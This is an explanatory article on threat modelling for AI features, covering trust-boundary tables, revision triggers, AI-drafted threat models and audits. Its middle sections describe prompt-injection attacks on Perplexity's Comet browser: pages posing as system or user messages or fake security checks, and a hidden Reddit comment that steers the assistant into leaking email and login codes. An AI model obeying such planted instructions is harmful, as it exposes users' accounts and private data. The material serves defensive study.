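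| 5. The memory store holds only listed choices and ticket numbers | Any other text in the store | Memory store |
| 6. The assistant receives preferences only for the account that the mail service or website login identifies | Another customer's preferences in a prompt | Memory store |

These fields can't store a home address or a manager's promise, so the first four invariants hold again. An attacker could still switch a customer's replies to German. A customer with a broken lamp would still have to describe it to the assistant, although staff could look up the earlier ticket. The team also revises its old assumption and writes it down as "no free text passes from one conversation to another."

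### Making sure that updates happen

Trail of Bits suggests, as one option, keeping the threat model in a text file beside the code. A developer can then change the code and the threat model in one proposal, and a reviewer sees both. The list *threat model files and documentation found in public github repos* (GitHub user andrew, 2025) includes projects that do this, such as Backstage, a tool for building developer portals. This arrangement suits programmers better than managers. Farah, who owns the shop's assistant, may never open the code repository, so somebody has to send her the parts that concern her. A shared document or an internal wiki also works if the people who must update it are comfortable with it.

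When design and coding happen together, Trail of Bits recommends that every large code change include an "update the threat model" step before merging. If design review comes first, the team updates the threat model then and checks it again when the code is finished. Another option is to make one engineer responsible for the updates. Apache Magpie has a firmer rule for some changes. A proposal for a new set of instructions that lets its agent draft fixes doesn't pass review unless it adds a row to the table of threats.

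Developers in a hurry may tick the box without reading the table, so the shop could write a short program that lists every source feeding the prompt and blocks the merge if any source has no row in the table. The program would have stopped the memory feature until somebody added the missing rows, though it couldn't check whether the rows were correct.

Changes outside the code need revision triggers, which are named events that oblige the team to update the threat model. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) suggests several, including a security incident, an attack on someone else's product and a lost sale in which the customer cited security concerns. It also recommends periodic reviews, such as an annual one. The shop might choose these:

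| Trigger | How the team finds out | What it checks again |
|---|---|---|
| New data reaches the prompt | The program blocks the merge | The table and every invariant |
| Someone changes a permission or a refund limit | The settings page asks Ruth, the orders developer, to approve it | What the receiver can do, and the impact scores |
| The model changes | The supplier's notice, or a shift in weekly test results | Likelihoods, and the test with forwarded scams |
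| Attackers breach a similar assistant elsewhere | Farah reads security news each month | Whether the same attack would work on the shop |
| A year passes | A calendar reminder | Assumptions and accepted risks |

Magpie's maintainers revise their threat model when they ship a new kind of component, when a component changes what it trusts, when certain security settings change, or when a security report fits none of the model's categories. Many of the risks they accept also have their own triggers for review. For example, Magpie trusts the computer's list of authorities that vouch for websites, and the maintainers will reconsider this if someone compromises an authority that vouches for a site Magpie uses.

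One of Magpie's triggers is a quarterly exercise in which people attack the system as its listed adversaries would. The document also lists this exercise among its known gaps because nobody has scheduled it, and the trigger won't work until someone runs the exercise.

### Tags that show where a claim came from

A statement such as "staff approve large refunds" may be a tested fact, a manager's recollection or a guess. The tags that Magpie's maintainers put on their claims separate these cases:

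| Tag | Meaning | Can it justify dismissing a security report? |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A file by the maintainers states it, and the tag cites the file | Yes |
| Maintainer, with a year and month | A maintainer confirmed it on the record | Yes |
| Assumption, with a question number | The drafter chose a cautious default, and nobody has confirmed it | No |
| Inferred, with a question number | The drafter worked it out from the code or from a missing feature | No |

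Numbering the open questions gives maintainers a list of doubts to resolve. In November 2026, a maintainer answered 11 of them after checking each answer against the code, and three remain open. Some answers narrowed the project's promises. For example, the maintainers wanted to promise that every program connecting to an outside service protects its passwords in transit. They could confirm this only for eight named programs, so they limited the promise to those and kept the broader version as a goal.

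The tags are less useful for spotting outdated claims. "Documented" has no date, so a claim can keep that tag after the code changes and its source file becomes wrong. The shop could avoid this by writing "tested by Ruth, 2 March" in the last column of its table. Anyone who changes the order service after that date would know to repeat the test.

### Magpie's backtest and the rubric behind it

Magpie's threat model follows a rubric from Alpha-Omega, a project that funds security work on open-source software. The rubric is on GitHub at alpha-omega-security/threat-model. Its 19 sections cover subjects such as trust boundaries, inputs, adversaries, promises, disclaimers, revision triggers and open questions. They also include a fixed set of verdicts for security reports. Apache Groovy's threat model uses similar verdicts and requires exactly one for each report.

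When someone reports a flaw in Magpie, a maintainer goes through these questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

1. Is it a known false alarm?
2. Is the affected component unsupported?
3. Does the flaw need an unsupported configuration?
4. Did another project's software fail although Magpie used it as documented?
5. Would the attacker need control of a trusted input?
6. Would the attacker need an ability that the threat model excludes?
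7. Does a disclaimer cover it?
8. Does it break a promise?

A "yes" to any of the first seven questions normally dismisses the report, and only a "yes" to the last makes it valid. If every answer is "no", the report has exposed a gap in the threat model, and the maintainers must examine it. Because disclaimers come before promises, an overly broad disclaimer could lead maintainers to dismiss a flaw that the project has promised to prevent.

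To find such mistakes, the maintainers ran a backtest, which tried the draft on about 40 past problems. They had no published security advisories to use, so they collected issues, code changes and alerts from a code scanner. The table lists the three parts of the draft that the backtest showed to be too broad, and the two that the later review found.

| Part of the draft | What it would have dismissed | Found by | Correction |
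|---|---|---|---|
| Development tools are unsupported | A test program followed file links out of its sandbox | Backtest | The tools are now in scope |
| Rules that forbid certain commands are only advisory | Rules meant to stop the agent from writing to files had no effect | Backtest | The disclaimer no longer covers rules for the agent program's own file tools |
| Limits on who may request an operation can't stop a determined agent | The agent could edit the policy file that restricted it | Backtest | The disclaimer no longer covers the policy file |
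| The container gateway is not a security boundary | Reports that one project's agent could reach another project's containers | Review | The disclaimer no longer covers the separation between projects |
| Failures in other projects' software are not Magpie's problem | Reports that hostile code in such software had escaped Magpie's controls | Review | These escapes now count against Magpie |

The backtest also found problems that had already been fixed but that no promise covered. In one, a specially written comment crashed a statistics dashboard. In another, contributors inherited one maintainer's personal settings. The maintainers added five promises for these gaps, raising the total from 31 to 36. A few items weren't security flaws, and there is still no verdict on one scanner alert.

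In November the maintainers reclassified every fixed problem under the revised threat model and dismissed none of them. This is weak evidence that the model is sound, because they had already corrected the draft to handle these same problems. Even 40 new problems would be a small sample. If using the model led maintainers to wrongly dismiss 7% of real flaws, there would still be a 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5%, chance that 40 independent flaws would reveal no mistake.

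A backtest can include only the kinds of problem that people have already noticed. It would have missed the two mistakes that the review found, because no past problem had exposed them. A project with few users or a new kind of feature will have especially few past problems to test against. A backtest for wrongful dismissals is also a poor test for false alarms, since a threat model that accepted every report would pass it. It also doesn't test whether the code keeps the project's promises.

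Still, a backtest takes little effort to repeat. Magpie's rules require one for every proposed change to the threat model. If the change would dismiss a problem the project once fixed, the maintainers must narrow the wording before they can accept it. Magpie's agent runs this check from written instructions, so the check depends on the agent following them. The shop could do the same by hand with a list of past incidents and near misses. The first entry would be Farah's discovery that order confirmations contained home addresses.

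### Threat models drafted by AI

An AI model can reread the whole design after every change, which few engineers have time to do. GitLab's staff use a Threat Model Agent to create and update threat models. The agent asks about the feature, then drafts a data-flow diagram, a table of threats and a classification of the data. The engineer confirms each threat before the agent includes it. The agent can also add threats from new functions to an existing threat model, or score it against a 22-point checklist.

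The feature team then reviews the result, followed by GitLab's security engineers. The feature team has to compare the agent's description with how the feature really works, and GitLab tells the team not to leave this check to the engineers. This division makes sense because the feature team is more likely to notice a data source missing from the diagram, while a security engineer is more likely to notice a missing attack. GitLab tells staff to select Claude Opus 5 or a stronger model because smaller models find noticeably fewer threats.

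Researchers have measured how much AI-drafted threat models leave out, with very different results. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used two applications deliberately built with flaws. The larger one, a banking application, had 63 known flaws, including ten in its AI customer support. The researchers gave their GPT-5-based tool the application's diagrams and descriptions, but not the list of flaws. An expert then counted how many flaws matched at least one threat in the tool's output.

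| Tool and input | Flaws covered, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool | 35 (56%) |
| GPT-5 tool, data-flow diagram only | 46 (73%) |
| GPT-5 tool, with some project documents | 54 (86%) |
| GPT-5 tool, with more project documents | 52 (83%) |
| GPT-5 tool, the last two results combined | 58 (92%) |

Microsoft's tool, which derives threats from a fixed library, missed all ten flaws in the AI customer support system. The GPT-5 tool found all ten in its best configurations. Giving it more documents didn't always help, but combining results did. Of the 58 flaws in the combined result, 48 appeared in both source results, six only in the one with fewer documents and four only in the one with more. A team that uses AI for threat modelling should therefore run it more than once, with different inputs.

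Adamov and colleagues tested their own tool on only two applications. They didn't count irrelevant threats, so a tool could score well even if it produced hundreds of vague warnings that wasted reviewers' time. The applications might also have been in GPT-5's training data, so the researchers renamed them to reduce the risk that the model would recognise them.

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI models with security engineers who had written threat models for 100 cloud systems, measuring how many of the engineers' threat categories each AI model reproduced. The best result was 98.7% for the six broad STRIDE classes but only 49.9% for the more specific techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The score doesn't penalise extra categories, so a model could do well on STRIDE by naming all six classes every time. A draft that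 lists "tampering" is of little use to a team unless it explains who could tamper with what.

AI tools do less well when their threat models are compared with experts' work. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models that six AI tools produced for two systems with biometric logins. The tools performed poorly compared with people, and were worst at finding the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested LLMs on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some missing from the reference list, but lacked an expert's depth and reliability.

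*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats into STRIDE classes. Models with extra training in cybersecurity or telecommunications didn't consistently beat general ones. Larger models usually did better, but not by enough to be reliable. Many of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may omit less.

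In a survey for *Auspex* (2025), a threat-modelling assistant, experts mostly agreed that its drafts were good and its threats realistic. This doesn't contradict the poorer results, because it is easier to judge listed threats than to notice missing ones. A feature team can guard against omissions by spending 15 minutes on its own list of writers and threats before it opens the agent's draft.

Using a second AI model as the reviewer is riskier. *ThreatForest* (2026), which generates diagrams of possible attacks, relied on a panel of language models for its quality scores. The paper acknowledges that such judges can share the generator's blind spots, and it doesn't measure how often the generator invents threats.

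Ordinary programs can do part of the work more accurately. *ACaM* (2026) automatically describes what an AI agent can do, which the fourth column of the shop's table records. The table below shows its published scores, averaged over ten agents. A perfect score is 1, and both missed and invented items lower the score.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.81 |
| Program that analyses the agent's code | 0.94 |
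| Both together | 0.97 |

An agent that drafts changes to the threat model is also an ingestion feature. Magpie's agent reads past security reports, some of which adversaries may have written. A reporter whose finding the maintainers rejected could plant a comment claiming that the team had agreed to ignore all such findings. If the agent added this to the list of known false alarms, the maintainers would dismiss similar reports at the first question. Magpie therefore requires every entry on that list to cite a claim already in the threat model, and it doesn't accept statements about what somebody supposedly agreed to.

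### The risk of paperwork

Updating a threat model takes time that developers could spend fixing flaws. GitLab calls this "extra" work but expects it to pay off. Microsoft warns that a security policy falls short against real threats when people treat it as a mechanical checklist. A threat model could satisfy all 22 points on GitLab's checklist and still omit an important attack. Microsoft also notes that new models and tools arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle.

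The time required depends mostly on how much the team tries to maintain. Suppose the shop merges 60 code changes a month, a developer spends one minute on the questions for each, and two of the changes each need an hour's work from two people. The total is five hours a month. The shop could reduce this by asking the questions only when a change affects the assistant's data sources, permissions or model. Maintaining a document as long as Magpie's would take far more time, and a small shop has no reason to try.

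Good figures on how often teams update their threat models are hard to find, and a threat model in a public repository may be years out of date. Magpie's change log has four entries between 7 May and 5 November 2026. The first two are four months apart and the last two only nine days apart, but the maintainers still had to add tools that had shipped in those nine days. Magpie is unusually careful about its documentation, so other projects probably update less often.

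Every three months, Ruth picks five merged changes at random and answers the questions again without looking at the original answers. If she finds a row missing from the table, the developers have probably been answering without thinking the questions through. If she finds none for a year, the team can check less often.

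## Brief threat models compared with full security audits

The invented shop has only a brief threat model, which takes a team hours or a few days and produces scenarios and recommendations. Nobody from outside has examined the code that enforces the shop's invariants. In a security audit, reviewers, usually outsiders, spend longer testing both the design and the code, and report the flaws they have confirmed. An audit costs far more than an afternoon's meeting, so the shop needs to know what auditors could find that its own team could not.

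### Scenarios, findings and code

Trail of Bits sells its TRAIL threat models in two versions. In the lightweight version, the consultants map the system, write a few threat scenarios and finish with summary recommendations. In 2023 they assessed Pacman, the program that installs software on Arch Linux. In one scenario, an attacker who can add packages to one of a user's repositories publishes a copy of a popular package with a higher version number. Pacman always installs the latest version it finds in any repository, so it would install the copy. In another, an attacker gets hold of a packager's signing key and signs a malicious version. Pacman had no setting to warn users about a changed signature.

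The consultants name the people and components involved in each scenario. They can write a scenario from knowledge of how Pacman chooses packages, without attacking anyone's computer.

In the comprehensive version, consultants combine scenarios and investigate further until they can report findings. For each finding, they explain how severe the problem is, how hard it would be for different attackers to exploit, and how to fix it immediately and in the long term. In the comprehensive Linkerd assessment of 2022, the consultants found that Linkerd's web dashboard had no access controls, so anyone who located its network address with a scanning tool could study the system's layout before attacking it. They also found that the service giving out routing information didn't limit how often a program could request it, so an attacker inside one application could overload the service.

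Even a comprehensive threat model isn't a code audit. Consultants can tell from the design that a service has no rate limit, but someone has to read or test the code to find a counting mistake in an existing limit. Trail of Bits treats code review, infrastructure review and fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it fails) as separate work that may follow.

| | Brief threat model | Comprehensive threat model | Security audit with code review |
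|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What could go wrong with this design? | Which of these dangers are real, and how serious are they? | Can we break the system as built? |
| Inputs | A sketch and someone who knows the feature | Documentation and long interviews | Source code and a working copy |
| People | Two to five, often the team itself | Security specialists and the builders | Security specialists, usually outsiders |
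| Time | 30 minutes to a few days | Longer, because scenarios need research | Often weeks |
| Output | Scenarios and recommendations | Findings with severity and fixes | Confirmed flaws, often with a working attack |
| Typical result | "A hotel listing could make the assistant cancel a booking" | "The dashboard has no access controls" | "A forged header gets past the login check" |
| Blind spots | Coding mistakes, and threats nobody thought of | Coding mistakes | Anything out of scope, and attacks nobody tried |
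| Out of date when | The design, the permissions or the list of writers changes | The same | The code or the AI model changes |

In practice the two overlap, because a good audit often begins with a threat model. The audit of Comet, an AI browser, began with one, and the browser's later history shows the limits of both methods.

### The Comet audit

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser. Comet's assistant sits in a sidebar, reads the page on the screen and can search the browsing history. It can also operate the browser much as a person would, so if the user has logged in to Gmail, it can read their email.

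Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes how the consultants first divided the system into two main trust zones. The user's computer held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers held the chat and agent sessions. They then looked at the assistant's tools, such as those for fetching a web address, controlling the browser and searching the history. These tools carried data between the zones, so an attacker who could influence the assistant might use them to take private data from a site where the user was logged in.

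In April 2025 the consultants tried it. They found four techniques that worked, often better in combination:

- **Instructions about the summary.** The user asks for a summary, and the page explains how to produce one.
- **A fake security check.** The page presents the attacker's instructions as a step for preventing abuse or validating content.
- **Fake system instructions.** The page imitates the format of messages from the assistant's developer.
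- **A fake request from the user.** The page imitates the format of the user's own messages.

They built five exploits from these techniques. Each began when the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and ended with the user's emails on the attacker's server. In several, the page directed the assistant to what looked like another part of the same site. That address redirected the browser to Gmail, and the assistant copied the user's messages as though they belonged to the page. One exploit used two pages. The first contained a fake user message authorising the assistant to share private information with the attacker's site, and the second used that permission.

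The threat model gave the testers a target and a route to it, but they could only learn which wording would work by testing it. One of their fake warnings contained three accidental spelling mistakes, and when they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. If they had spelled it correctly at first, they might have recorded that attack as a failure. An unsuccessful attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a fix that stops one exploit may not stop a slightly different one.

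Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credited the consultants with helping the company find and close these gaps before launch. Trail of Bits doesn't report how often each exploit worked or what Perplexity changed in response.

### Brave's finding after the launch

On 25 July 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave told Perplexity about a closely related flaw in its Comet browser. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reports that when a user asked for a summary of a web page, Comet passed part of the page to its language model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's instructions.

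Their demonstration hid the instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. A user opened the discussion and clicked the button for a summary. The assistant looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and started a login that sent a one-time code to that address. It read the code in Gmail and posted the address and the code in a reply on Reddit. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the account.

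The attacker in this demonstration only needs to be able to comment on someone else's website. The stolen data leaves through Reddit, so a filter that blocked suspicious sites would probably have allowed it, much as Microsoft's list of approved domains allowed data out in the *EchoLeak* attack.

Perplexity put in a first fix on 27 July, and Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, so Brave published the details on 20 August. Further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* explains that Brave disclosed another version of the attack in October, with the instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background. The software that extracted text from the screenshot picked up these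 instructions, which a person looking at it would miss.

Brave had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw, because it competes with Comet and was building a similar assistant. But consultants working for Perplexity had demonstrated much the same weakness three months earlier, which makes Brave's account easier to believe. Trail of Bits expects similar attacks on any agent that can use a browser and a logged-in session, and *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* describes later disclosures by Brave's team as evidence of an industry-wide problem.

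The threat model and the tests had both worked. Perplexity could block the exploits it knew about, but the attack route stayed open as long as a model that had read a stranger's page could also open the user's email. To close it, Perplexity would have to change what the assistant is allowed to do. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs access to email when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion. A suitable invariant might be "while summarising a page, the assistant can't open any other page". Ordinary code could enforce this, and it would have stopped all five April exploits and the Reddit attack, whatever their wording or spelling.

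The invariant can't apply to harder cases such as booking a flight, where the user wants the assistant to visit other sites. For such tasks, Chaikin and Sahib recommend running the agent separately from ordinary browsing and asking the user to confirm each sensitive action. They also suggest checking the model's proposed actions against the user's request. If another language model does the checking, NCC Group's objection to using models as validators applies.

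### What auditors find in AI software

Comet is a single product, and its weaknesses may not be typical. In late 2024 and early 2025, the security firm Ada Logics reviewed 25 popular open-source AI projects, including agents and tools for training and running models. Korczynski and Korczynski, who carried out the work, spent only four hours reading each project's code by hand, which they call the bare minimum.

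In those 100 hours they found ten flaws specific to AI, or one for every ten hours of reading. They divide the flaws into three kinds:

- **Prompt injection.** One application used text markers to separate ordinary messages from privileged system messages, but didn't remove those markers from what users typed. A user could type a marker and turn the rest of a message into a system instruction.
- **Data taint.** Two applications downloaded data, for training or for the model's context, without checking that it was the data they expected. Someone who took over the server could replace it.
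- **Attacker-controlled hallucination.** One application let users upload documents and ask questions about them. A hostile document could make the model give dangerous health advice, leave out other documents or contradict them.

Korczynski and Korczynski found the flaw in the document application by thinking about its threat model, and couldn't point to any line of code as the cause. The application was meant for untrusted files, such as PDFs from strangers that a professional might well upload, but it had no protection against hostile ones. They admit that no current mechanism prevents such attacks. A maintainer could reasonably reply that this is a limit of language models and not a flaw in the application, but users need to know about it either way.

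They also looked at how the projects were run:

| Practice | Result among the 25 projects |
|---|---|
| Scanning the code for security flaws | 19 did none |
| Checking signatures, checksums or the origin of downloaded data | No project did |
| Using other people's software with known flaws | 20 did, five of them with 100 or more flawed components |
| Explaining how to report a flaw | 16 had no policy |
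| Having two maintainers approve every change | No project did so consistently |

Thirteen of the 25 projects had disclosed vulnerabilities in the previous two years, and all but one of those vulnerabilities were of traditional kinds rather than specific to AI. The other twelve projects had disclosed none, but Korczynski and Korczynski saw no sign that anyone had looked for any. The fuzzing they added to one project has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

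An audit of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, found a more traditional flaw. Alpha-Omega funded the audit, and the security company X41 D-Sec carried it out with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges such reviews. A company that runs vLLM can require an access key for requests whose address begins with "/v1". vLLM rebuilt the address using the Host header, which the sender fills in, before checking for the key. An unusual value in that header could produce an address that no longer began with "/v1", and vLLM would then skip the check. The flaw, published on 2 June 2026, scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity, according to CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass Allows Unauthenticated AI Inference Access*. It affected every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0, according to NixOS's *vLLM*.

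### What a boundary table could have predicted

A trust-boundary table would have anticipated some of these flaws and missed others completely.

| Flaw | What the table would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A web page makes Comet send out email | A stranger's text reaches a model that can open Gmail | Which wordings work |
| A user's text becomes a system instruction | A user's text enters the prompt, with markers as the only check | That the program leaves markers in the user's text |
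| Replaced training or context data | Data arrives from an outside server with no check | Very little |
| A hostile document distorts the answers | A stranger's file enters the prompt with no check | How much harm it can do |
| vLLM skips its key check | Anyone who passes the check can use the model | That the check trusts the Host header |
| Bugs found by fuzzing | At most, which program receives untrusted input | The bugs themselves |

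The table works best for finding missing checks, as with the data-taint flaws, but badly for finding mistakes in existing ones. A team using vLLM, for example, would probably have written "access key" in the check column and moved on to the next row.

A very detailed table might have listed the Host header separately and recorded that the sender controls it. Few teams would, or should, go that far for every field of every request. The "how we know" column is more realistic. If the entry beside the access key had been "documented" rather than "tested", an auditor with limited time would have known that nobody had tried to bypass it.

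### Experiments with human threat modellers

Better columns don't help with threats the team never thinks of. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how many threats people miss. They taught STRIDE to 57 master's students over three years and had them analyse a newspaper publisher's online system in teams of three to five. The students had about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of possible threats.

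Experts then compared each team's work with the threats in the catalogue that applied to the system. They calculated two scores:

precision = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + overlooked threats)

In the first two years, the average team listed 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. In the third year, the system had login and permission checks, and the teams drew much larger diagrams.

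| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average number of elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Average work per team, adding up members' time | 25 hours | 74 hours |
| Correct threats per hour spent identifying them | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Most of what the students wrote was right, but they missed about two thirds of the threats. Results varied widely between teams. The best team found 53 threats and missed two, while the weakest found eight and missed 52. Without the best team, average recall was 29% across the other nine. The number of threats a team correctly identified had no clear link to the hours it worked. The students generally rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed.

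Besides recall, threat modelling can improve security requirements. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams all wrote requirements that simply assumed some kind of login existed. Afterwards, their requirements covered hard-to-guess passwords, session expiry and monitoring for suspicious logins. Scandariato and colleagues observed this in only four teams and treat it as a starting point for further research.

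The participants were students who all analysed the same system. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports similar values for one form of STRIDE, but warns that the conditions differed too much for a direct comparison. The students were also aiming for a complete list. At the students' pace, an analyst would have needed up to seven working days to go through every element of the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest.

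A team with only one afternoon has to put finding the worst threats ahead of finding all of them. In an industrial case study, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019, *Finding Security Threats That Matter*) compared considering risk from the beginning with leaving it until the end. Participants who left it until the end finished sooner and found more medium- and low-priority threats, but those who considered it from the beginning found twice as many high-priority threats. This supports Mozilla's habit of asking early about the worst outcome.

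Professionals working on their own systems did well in a field study at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues gave 25 of its staff one hour of training in a military planning method called Center of Gravity (*The Battle for New York*). Each person identified the asset their work most depended on, listed what it needed to function, considered how an attacker could take those things away, and then wrote a defence plan.

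On average, this took each person 37 minutes. Together they proposed 147 measures. By their own estimate, a third of these were new to the organisation and nearly another third improved on existing defences. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats identified, though only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. A month later, 20 of the 25 people said they regularly used threat modelling in their work. Over 120 days, the measures the organisation adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to fixes for three previously unknown flaws in public web servers.

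Stevens and colleagues had no comparison group, so another method, or an hour spent thinking about security, might have worked just as well. The participants were volunteers, and the organisation's own leaders judged their plans. The 541 blocked attempts are still better evidence than a questionnaire, because the new defences covered places where the organisation had previously had none.

### How far the experiments apply to AI

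Neither experiment involved a language model, and the Belgian students' scores are especially hard to generalise to AI systems. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, which was written before prompt injection existed. The 36% therefore measures how well people apply a known list. The list for AI systems is newer and probably less complete, so a team can apply it perfectly and still miss an attack.

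An ingestion feature is also much smaller than a newspaper's publishing system. The shop could describe its one new data source in five rows, and a team is less likely to lose track in five rows than in a diagram with 47 elements. Recall for ingestion features could therefore be higher or lower than 36%, and I would not use that figure to predict it.

The New York results carry over more easily, because they depended on people knowing their own workplace. One member of the support staff used the method to recognize the danger of a wiki and a shared drive with wide-open permissions. If an AI assistant later retrieved passages from that wiki, the same knowledge would supply the first row of the assistant's trust-boundary table. But one of the two participants who found the method unhelpful objected that he couldn't see the part of the system that was in the cloud. A team that rents its language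 model has the same difficulty.

### Cheap scanning and the flood of reports

Since these studies, AI models have made it much easier to search code for flaws. In April 2026, CNCF, the foundation that looks after Kubernetes and other cloud software, warned that people with little expertise could now find real vulnerabilities by giving simple prompts to ordinary commercial models. They could just as easily produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. Maintainers, many of whom work in their spare time, may need hours or days to evaluate each report.

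Using AI models to search code for vulnerabilities narrows one gap between a brief threat model and an audit. A small team can now spend an afternoon on its threat model and run this search the next day, whereas the search once required a specialist. Attackers can run the same search, so a clean audit from last year is less reassuring than it used to be.

The scarce resource is now the time of people who can judge the results, and a written threat model saves some of that time. Suppose a project receives 40 reports a month and each takes three hours to evaluate, which is 120 hours in total. If the threat model lets a maintainer dismiss 25 of them in ten minutes each, the total falls to about 49 hours.

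CNCF advises maintainers to write a threat model before they start scanning, and to list the kinds of bug that people often report but that aren't vulnerabilities. For example, if a program already requires full administrator rights, a user's ability to do what an administrator can do isn't a vulnerability. People who run scanners should have the scanners read the threat model first, so that they never file such reports. Maintainers can also give a language model a report and the threat model, and ask which part of the threat model the flaw would violate. A reporter who disagrees with an exclusion should start a discussion about the threat model instead of filing the report.

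vLLM's documentation shows how a written assumption can settle a report. vLLM's *Security* guide states that traffic between the computers in a vLLM cluster is insecure by default, and that operators must put them on an isolated network. A scanner that reported the unprotected traffic would only be repeating the guide. For a company that runs vLLM, though, the same sentence belongs in its own threat model as a duty, because the vLLM developers have left that protection to the operator.

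The vulnerability-reporting site huntr lists five reports about vLLM filed between 26 and 30 March 2026, all marked as duplicates or not applicable. The listing doesn't give reasons or show whether AI was involved in the reports. One concerned the component where X41 later found the way around the key check, so a rejected report doesn't mean that a component is secure.

Filtering can dismiss a real flaw if an exclusion is too broad, as Magpie's backtest showed. When a scanner does the filtering, nobody may ever see what it discarded. It would be sensible to have the scanner list the findings it excludes and to read a few of them each month.

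CNCF also gives low priority to reports without a working demonstration. This rule works well for ordinary bugs, which usually behave the same way every time, but less well for prompt injection, where an attack may work once in 500 attempts or only with the right spelling mistakes. For these flaws, a maintainer could accept a demonstration that uses a stand-in for the model, like the earlier test of the rule about reply addresses.

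### Choosing between them

A brief threat model is enough when a successful attack would do little damage, or when a few simple checks in code limit the damage and the team can test those checks itself. For example, it is enough for an assistant that reads public hotel listings and answers questions, with no access to trip histories or bookings. Marta could still mislead a customer about her hotel, but an auditor could do little about that.

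An audit is worthwhile when a lot depends on code that is hard to get right. vLLM's key check is one example, because anyone on the internet may be able to test it and thousands of other systems may rely on it. Another is an agent that works inside a user's logged-in accounts, where one mistake can expose everything in them. An audit is also worth considering if the threat model contains a severe threat whose only check is marked "guess".

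If a team does both, the threat model should normally come first. Trail of Bits uses a lightweight threat model to narrow a later code review or fuzzing project to a few scenarios or components, and advises clients who want both services to book them together in that order. It benefits from this advice because it sells both, but CNCF, which doesn't sell audits, recommends the same order for maintainers who scan their own code. Korczynski and Korczynski likewise considered each project's users, deployment and exposure to untrusted input before they spent their four hours on the code. A team may also decide to remove a permission after an hour with a diagram, which saves paying an auditor to test it.

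The order can differ for a system already in use. If customers' records may be leaking, the team should test the suspected route that day and draw the diagram afterwards.

The invented shop could launch its email assistant with just the brief threat model and its own tests, because refunds are off and the assistant can reply only to the sender. Before Owen turns refunds on, the shop could hire a tester to examine only the order, refund and mail services. The shop would give the tester the trust-boundary table and the invariants, and ask them to try to break invariant 4 first, because a mistake in the order service could expose the records of 30,000 customers.
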